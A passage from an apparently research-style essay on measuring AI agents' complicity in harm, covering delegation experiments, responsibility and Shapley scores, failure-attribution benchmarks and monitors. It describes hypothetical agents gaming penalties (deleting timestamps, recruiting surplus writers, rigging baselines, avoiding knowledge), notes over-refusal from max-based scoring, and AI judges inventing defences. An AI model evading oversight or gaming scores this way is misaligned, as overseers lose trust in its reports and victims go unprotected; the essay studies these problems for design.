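Dictators took advantage of this, with 56% delegating when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't punish anyone. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other participants played ten rounds, delegation increased from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

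Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with their own measure of responsibility. It divides responsibility among the players according to how much of the rise in the probability of the unfair split, measured from before anyone acted, each player's move produced. If the unfair split does not happen, nobody is responsible. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions.

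The measure also assigns very little responsibility to delegators. At the frequencies in the experiment, the probability of the unfair split was about 0.39 at the start, 0.40 once the dictator had delegated, and 1 once the second player had chosen it. The dictator's share is therefore 0.01/0.61, or about 2%, although he lost about a quarter of the points deducted from the two players. (The receivers may have expected different frequencies.) If this measure set the penalty, an agent would be penalized very little for delegating whenever people already expected it to behave about as badly as its delegate. However, the agent could not lower its score by leaving the decision to a die, because the measure assigns no share to chance and the agent remains fully responsible if the harm results.

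People also delegate dishonesty to machines. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the number, and higher reports earned more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. The proportion fell when an AI system reported for them, and it fell furthest when they had the least to spell out:

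- About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the system should report for each roll.
- About half were honest when they chose examples of earlier players' behaviour from which the system would learn.
- Only 12–16% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to decide on a particular false report. This makes the conditions hard to compare exactly, but it also makes vague goals attractive to an agent that wants to avoid knowing how its sub-agents will meet them. A score that counted only what the agent explicitly ordered would miss most of the harm caused this way.

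In the studies' die-roll task, GPT-4 as a go-between followed fully dishonest instructions in 93% of cases, and human go-betweens did so in 42%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current systems may differ. Whatever the compliance rates, a measure based on probabilities gives the right incentive, because using a more compliant go-between raises the score, as long as the model includes the path through the go-between's decision. If agent 1's request would lead to a pivotal testimonial with a probability of 0.93, agent 1's degree of blame is 0.93. If a more reluctant go-between lowers that probability to 0.42, agent 1's degree of blame is 0.42.

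### The innocent agent

Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that criminal law addresses delegation by treating someone who gets an unsuspecting person to carry out a crime as a perpetrator, not merely an accessory. The unsuspecting person is called an "innocent agent". In the English case of *Saunders & Archer*, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murdering the child, but the wife was not. In *Cogan & Leak*, the court treated a husband as a principal in the rape of his wife, although the man he had persuaded to have intercourse with her believed that she consented.

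The equivalent in a causal model is to treat an innocent go-between's decision as a mechanism that carries out the instructions. If neither of agent 1's sub-agents knows about the fraud, they no longer count as parties, and agent 1's Shapley share rises from 1/6 back to 1/4.

Adopting the doctrine as it stands would create two new loopholes. One is that Agent 1 could tell its sub-agents exactly what the testimonial was for. They would then no longer be innocent, and Agent 1's share would fall back to 1/6. The designer can prevent this by treating everyone an agent instructs as a mechanism, whatever they know, when computing that agent's score. The drawback is that a supervisor then receives the full penalty for wrongs that well-informed subordinates freely chose to help with.

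The other loophole comes from the half of the doctrine that clears the person who carries out the crime. Krook notes that the law does not currently regard AI systems as capable of having a guilty mind. If a designer followed the law on this point, agent 1 would itself be an innocent instrument of the seller, with a score of 0. The designer should therefore use the doctrine only to raise the score of whoever gives the instructions, not to lower the score of whoever follows them.

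Splitting a job hides the fraud from the agents doing it. Suppose the seller asks one agent to describe a blender, another to invent a customer's name and a third to edit a photograph. Anyone who saw all three orders would recognise the fake, but each agent sees only its own. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that its piece is a necessary part of a fraud, each has a degree of blame of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.25, so each accepts a fee of 1.

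Krook observes that a hired helper who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance. That rule can apply to an agent with grounds for suspicion, but each of these three agents has very few. If all three are copies of one model, the designer can pool the copies' information and score each copy by the combined evidence. But pooling lets information from one customer's job affect how the system treats another, which may breach confidentiality. Pooling also fails if the seller spreads the work across different companies' agents.

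### Choosing the model and the baseline

The degree of responsibility depends on which variables the model includes, and an agent that controls the records can exploit this. Suppose the marketplace reads only the first three of five testimonials, and agent 1's is one of them. If agent 1 deletes the timestamps, the best remaining model may include only who wrote a testimonial, in which case agent 1's score falls from 1 to 1/3. If agent 1 also persuades the other four to sell their testimonials as a package, all or none, its score falls to 0.

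The designer could compute the score under several plausible models and use the highest. Models that leave out the timing, or treat the other testimonials as a package, would then not affect the score, and agent 1 would score 1. The agent should not choose the list of models, though adding models cannot lower the maximum.

The same property means that this repair can also make the agent refuse honest work. With λ = 5 and a fee of 1, an agent refuses any job if even one model assigns it an expected responsibility above 0.2. Suppose that nine models assign an honest editing job a responsibility of 0.02 and a tenth assigns it 0.25. Using the average, 0.043, the penalty would be about 0.2 and the agent would take the job. Using the maximum, the penalty is 1.25, which exceeds the fee, so the agent turns the job down. A long enough list of models would stop the agent from doing almost anything.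 The designer therefore needs a standard for which models are plausible, and has to defend that standard just as they would have to defend the choice of a single model.

An agent could also lower its score by changing the baseline, because counterfactual harm is zero if the harm also occurs in the default. Agent 1 could set up an automatic service that sends the seller a fake testimonial whenever agent 1 does not send one itself. If two others have written testimonials, the fraud now succeeds whether agent 1 writes or refuses, so agent 1's counterfactual harm and blameworthiness for writing both fall from 1 to 0.

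The natural repair is to take the baseline from before the agent set anything up, so that the comparison is with a world without the automatic service. Agent 1's score then returns to 1. But the longer the agent has been running, the more the designer has to guess how that world would have developed. An agent that took over a marketplace's screening a year ago would be held responsible for every fake its predecessor would have caught, and nobody knows which those are.

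### A minimum charge for knowing help

An agent that knows it is helping can lower its score by recruiting, waiting, assuming that others will write or raising the cost of refusal. Setting a minimum score for knowingly helping limits all four. With λ = 5 and a fee of 1, a minimum of 0.25 makes the penalty at least 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so writing is worth at most 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, however many others write. For the penalty to outweigh the fee, the minimum has to exceed the fee divided by λ, so a fee of 2 would require more than 0.4.

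Beckers's α, the weight that he gives to causing the harm, already works in a similar way.

A minimum charge gives an agent more reason to avoid learning whether it is helping a fraud. Suppose that the minimum applies once the agent thinks fraud more likely than not, and that four others are certain to write. At a probability of fraud of 0.49, agent 1's degree of blame is 0.49/3 ≈ 0.16, the penalty is 0.82, and writing is worth 0.18. At 0.51 the minimum applies and writing is worth −0.25. Agent 1 would therefore rather not read anything that might raise the probability above one half. The designer can remove this jump by applying the minimum within each situation where the agent helps the fraud and weighting it by the probability of that situation, as the degree of blame does with responsibility. This also weakens the charge, since an agent that is only half sure then faces only half the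 minimum.

The minimum penalty also applies to help that most people would excuse. An agent that helps a victim pay a ransom knows it is contributing to extortion, so it is penalized even if the ransom saves the victim's life. Making an exception for cases like this means deciding which contributions to a wrong are justified, and none of the scores provides a way to do that.

### Ignoring chosen causal paths

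A designer could remove the agent's reason for looking for loopholes instead of closing each one separately. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which reward an agent only for effects that do not pass through certain "delicate" variables. For example, a system rewarded for pleasing its users could gain by changing what they want. If the objective ignores any effect on reward that comes through changes in the users' preferences, the system has no incentive to manipulate those preferences.

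For a complicity penalty, the delicate variables would be the inputs that produce discounts, such as the number of other contributors or the cost of refusing. The designer computes the score with each variable held at the value it would have had if the agent had not interfered. If two others have written and agent 1 recruits two more, the designer leaves out the recruits and the score remains 1. If agent 1 signs a contract that makes refusal cost 1.8, the designer still computes the score with a refusal cost of 0.

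The designer has to be careful about which paths to ignore, because accomplices do harm through other people. Suppose that only one other agent has written. Agent 1 recruits one more writer and supplies the third testimonial itself. With the recruit treated as absent, there are only two testimonials and no fraud, so agent 1 would score 0 for organising it. One solution is to compute the score both with and without the ignored paths and to charge the higher:

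| Situation | All paths counted | Recruits treated as absent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two others have written; agent 1 recruits two and writes | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| One other has written; agent 1 recruits one and writes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This method removes the benefit of interfering with the marked variables, but an agent may have other reasons to interfere. It may still recruit a surplus writer because the seller pays a commission, and its penalty is then no higher than if it had written alone. The method also doesn't deter an agent that waits for volunteers, because the agent has done nothing to increase their number. Deterring waiting still requires a minimum penalty. Finally, the method depends on the designer having marked every input that can lower the penalty. An agent that finds an unmarked one, such as the timestamps on the marketplace's records, has as much reason to change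 it as before.

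## Measuring causal contribution in working AI systems

A designer who has closed every loophole still has to compute the score for agents at work. That takes computing time, a record of what each agent did, and a way to find out what would have happened otherwise. Some scores also depend on what the agent believed.

### How hard the scores are to compute

An act's degree of responsibility depends on the minimum number of changes needed to make the act pivotal. Chockler and Halpern describe a way to find this number by repeated halving. In a model with 1,000 variables, one first asks whether 500 changes would be enough, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. About ten such questions determine the degree of responsibility.

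Each question is hard to answer because there are far too many possible sets of changes to try them all. If every variable has only two values, such as "wrote" and "did not write", a proposed set is quick to check. Many scheduling problems and logic puzzles are like this, and nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them. If variables can have three or more values, even checking a proposed set can be hard, because the original Halpern–Pearl definition requires the outcome to still occur when any combination of the intermediate variables returns to its actual values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable.

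Chockler and Halpern prove that no method avoids this in general. They show how to turn any problem from a well-known hard class into a causal model whose degree of responsibility gives the answer, so a fast method that worked for every model would also solve every problem in the class quickly.

These results concern the worst case. For the fake testimonials, the number of changes always equals the number of surplus writers. There is no such formula for a team of language-model agents that message one another and call tools.

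The Shapley value is hard to compute for a different reason. What an agent adds to a group depends on who is already in it, so the formula compares every possible group with and without the agent. Five writers and a seller require 32 comparisons per agent, and 30 parties require more than 500 million. In Mu and Najib's version, scoring each group also requires finding how everyone outside it could make the harm least likely. They prove that the memory needed to check statements about responsibility grows manageably with the size of the model, but the time may still grow exponentially.

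Sampling helps because the Shapley value is an average over the orders in which agents can join the group. If group scores lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 random orders will usually be enough to estimate an agent's share to within 0.01. Estimates of very small shares remain rough. With a hundred writers, for example, agent 1 would complete the fraud in only about three of the 10,000 orders.

### What outcome statistics leave out

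All these calculations start from a causal model, but records of what happened may fit several models equally well. Suppose a writing agent polishes product pages, and dishonest sellers pass the marketplace's check half the time whether or not their pages are polished. Polishing may make no difference, or half the reviewers may pass only polished pages while the other half distrust smooth prose and pass only unpolished ones. The agent's expected counterfactual harm is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

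As with the two medical treatments, even a randomised trial could not distinguish these cases. It could measure the degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs, but this degree is 0 in both cases.

If all five writers always supply testimonials and the fraud always succeeds, the records also don't show how many testimonials the marketplace requires. Agent 1's degree of responsibility could therefore be anywhere from 1/5, if one testimonial is enough, to 1, if all five are needed. To narrow that range, someone would have to observe cases in which fewer agents wrote.

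The way researchers collect cases can also mislead them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks on AI agents. Its builders had delivered the harmful content through a response from an online service in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. That route accounted for nearly the same share of the successful attacks, 84.9%, so the high figure does not show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data were compatible with service responses being either more or less dangerous than the alternative.

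### Recording who contributed

Better records would solve part of the problem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want agent systems to keep a continuous record of which components influenced each step and who is answerable for them. The parties they have in mind are people and organisations, such as a model's developer, the maintainer of a tool or the operator of a platform. They define party p's causal contribution to a harm ω in a run τ as

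κ(p, ω, τ) = P(ω | τ) − P(ω | τ₋ₚ)

where τ₋ₚ is a version of the run that removes or neutralises the party's decisions but preserves its role. The designer still has to choose a baseline, since someone must decide what a neutral occupant of the role would do. For an agent that screens testimonials, it could be a competent screener or one that approves everything.

Hu and colleagues add the condition that a party is responsible only for harms that a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen, given the information it had or could be expected to have. A party therefore gains nothing by keeping poor documentation. Each party's responsibility is proportional to κ if the harm was foreseeable and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring.

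Hu and colleagues also require responsibility to be positive whenever κ is positive and the harm was foreseeable, so that a real contribution cannot go unnoticed in a complex system. But κ can still miss a contribution when more parties help than are needed. Like the but-for test, it is 0 for each of five writers when three are enough. The knowledge condition is also all-or-nothing, so it treats a party that should have suspected fraud the same as one that should have been certain of it, once both count as able to foresee it.

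Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. To show that it could be estimated while a task is running, they trained monitors to predict from the log of an unfinished run whether it would soon fail. On four benchmarks, including web browsing and customer service, the monitors were much better than chance at identifying runs that were about to fail, and better than a language model without special training.

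One kind of monitor sorts partial runs into states that a person can inspect. In the web-browsing tasks, a state that Hu and colleagues label as a misaligned search query had a failure risk of 0.51, compared with 0.04 for a search suited to the task. Runs typically reached the misaligned state a quarter of the way through. Such warnings could let an operator intervene before any damage is done.

They are not estimates of κ, however, because the experiments never removed a party to test whether the run would have gone better without it, and they predicted failed tasks, not harm to third parties. One of the warning states in customer service, with a risk of 0.34, covers refusals of requests that break company policy, such as buying insurance after booking. A run may often fail after such a refusal even if refusing was right. Hu and colleagues trace the misaligned search to a tool developer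 who set no limits on retrieval, but this is their own judgement of the case, which the monitor did not test.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

A more developed line of research concerns how to identify which agent and which step caused a team of language-model agents to fail. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) describe the target as the earliest erroneous step that is decisive in the failure. Finding that step is difficult because agents repeat one another's mistakes and later steps may correct an early error.

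In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced a collection of failures called Who&When. Its best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the step responsible more than 14.2% of the time. Results have improved since then. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams and 29.1% of runs by hand-built teams, whose runs are about six times as long on average. *ReCast* (2026) reports that two recent language models, prompted to examine runs step by step, found the right step 16–32% of the time.

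The highest figure comes from Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, who trained a small model to rank the steps of a run by their wording. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the failures arose:

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, hand-built teams | 73.0% | 29.1% |
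| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | – | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Deliberately inserted errors | – | 90.9% |

The inserted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, which replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then introduces a mistake. This makes the correct answer certain, but the inserted mistake may look different from the rest of the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such differences in the benchmark. The 27.1% for natural failures is therefore a better guide to performance in deployment, although stronger models than those tested may do better.

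Even perfect accuracy at this task would not let a designer measure complicity. Researchers often define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. If five agents write fake testimonials and three are enough for the fraud to work, no single correction stops it, so there is no decisive step. The search also starts from a failed task, but an agent that writes a convincing fake testimonial has succeeded at its task, so somebody has to record the customers' losses before anyone can ask who contributed to them.

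Pakhomov and Nijkamp object more generally to diagnosing failures by reading transcripts, because a transcript cannot show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the system to an intermediate state, change only the suspected cause and run it again. For agent 1, that would mean restoring the system to the moment of choice and rerunning the case with a refusal.

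Restoring a state is hard to do accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator, and once it was included, every copy matched the original. The tests used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final results were the same throughout, so it is unclear how often such errors would change a verdict about responsibility.

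Measuring a small effect by replaying a case also takes many runs. When each of the other four writers contributes with probability 0.9, agent 1's testimonial raises the chance of fraud by about 0.05. Measuring that increase to within 0.02 would take more than 500 replays with the testimonial and as many without it. And a designer can replay software, but not a human seller or the customers.

Some developers already use replay when they can. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents in commercial use, describes rerunning failures with a different model, different instructions or different tools. If the cause remains unclear, the system labels the case "multi-cause or unknown". That is sensible when the aim is to avoid retraining a model for mistakes caused by a broken tool. But setting a penalty requires a number even in these cases, which are likely to include harms with more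 contributors than were needed to cause them.

Letting the judge run code can also help. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge that could run code and tests scored 0.833 for agreement with human annotators on failures in a software benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators scored 0.929 with one another. Weaker judges tended to blame defects in the task and come up with plausible defences of the agent. A complicity penalty that relied on such a judge would be too low, and an agent trained against it could learn which defences the judge accepts.

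### Inferring what an agent believes about harm

The degree of blame and expected counterfactual harm can both depend on the agent's own probabilities, which do not appear in a log of its actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could infer about those probabilities. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best action according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each action match the actual effects in the setting where people observe it.

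Suppose that each case turns out either well or badly for the person affected. Let g be the probability that it turns out well if the agent acts, and g₀ the probability if it takes the baseline action. The harm that the agent expects to cause is the probability, in its own model, that the case turns out badly if it acts but would have turned out well under the baseline. The upper limit on this is the one that Richens and colleagues suggest for an unknown causal model, and observed behaviour also sets a lower limit:

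max(0, g₀ − g) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(g₀, 1 − g)

(Bellot and colleagues print different limits, which would make the harm 1 when both actions always turn out well. The limits above follow from their definition.)

If the customers' outcomes are on record, the same limits apply to an agent that helps sellers:

| Customer keeps their money if the agent refuses | Customer keeps their money if the agent helps | Harm the agent expects to cause |
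|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The range is narrow when customers would almost always have been safe without the agent's help, and it disappears when they would certainly have been safe. It is widest when the fraud was equally likely to succeed or fail without the agent. Even a narrow range can include values that call for different decisions. With λ = 5 and a fee of 0.4, an agent in the second row should accept the job if it expects a harm of 0.05 and refuse if it expects 0.10.

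An agent's beliefs about a new setting are harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. They construct two causal models that both fit all the observations, then ask what would happen if another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at one level. In one model, the first treatment would succeed 80% of the time and the second 20%, but in the other the rates would be 40% and 80%, so the better choice is reversed. An observer who has seen only the original patients can't tell which model the AI is using. If the observer knows that the setting has changed but not how, they can't rule out any decision.

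The grounding assumption is more troublesome for a complicity penalty. It requires the agent's beliefs to match the facts, at least in the setting where people have observed the agent. But a penalty takes beliefs into account largely because they can differ from the facts, as when an agent has not read the brief or overestimates how many others will write. Bellot and colleagues show how to allow for a limited mismatch, though this makes the limits wider. They also note that an agent may have learned to pursue something other than the outcome people measure. If nothing connects the two, people cannot use its past choices to infer what it will prefer in a new setting.

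Scoring the agent by what a reasonable agent would have believed avoids this problem, and other people can inspect and dispute the estimate of those beliefs.

### Written guidance on facilitated harm

AI companies currently describe these distinctions in words. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for harms it causes directly than for harms that occur through a third party's free actions. It also treats harm Claude causes on its own initiative as worse than harm it causes on instruction. Writing a fake testimonial at a seller's request would be judged less harshly on both counts, although the constitution also tells Claude to consider how severe and how likely the harm is.

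Counterfactual impact is a factor in the constitution, so giving someone freely available information counts for less, much as some of the scores fall when other people would have helped anyway. Counterfactual impact doesn't affect the hard constraints, so Claude must refuse to assist a bioweapons attack even if the attacker could find another helper.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, made similar distinctions. Models were not to facilitate illicit behaviour, and they were to refuse otherwise acceptable help when a user had revealed an intention to harm someone. On dangerous subjects, they could give neutral factual information but not detailed, actionable instructions. These rules depend on what the model knows and how much its help contributes, but they do not assign a score to either.

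Anthropic's constitution mentions numbers when it asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other requests are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because little damage could result. The numbers illustrate how likely misuse might be and do not measure Claude's share of the responsibility. They also apply to a policy for answering everyone who sends the message. Refusing at odds of one in a million denies an answer to nearly a million harmless people, so it makes sense only if a single misuse would be worse than all those refusals together.
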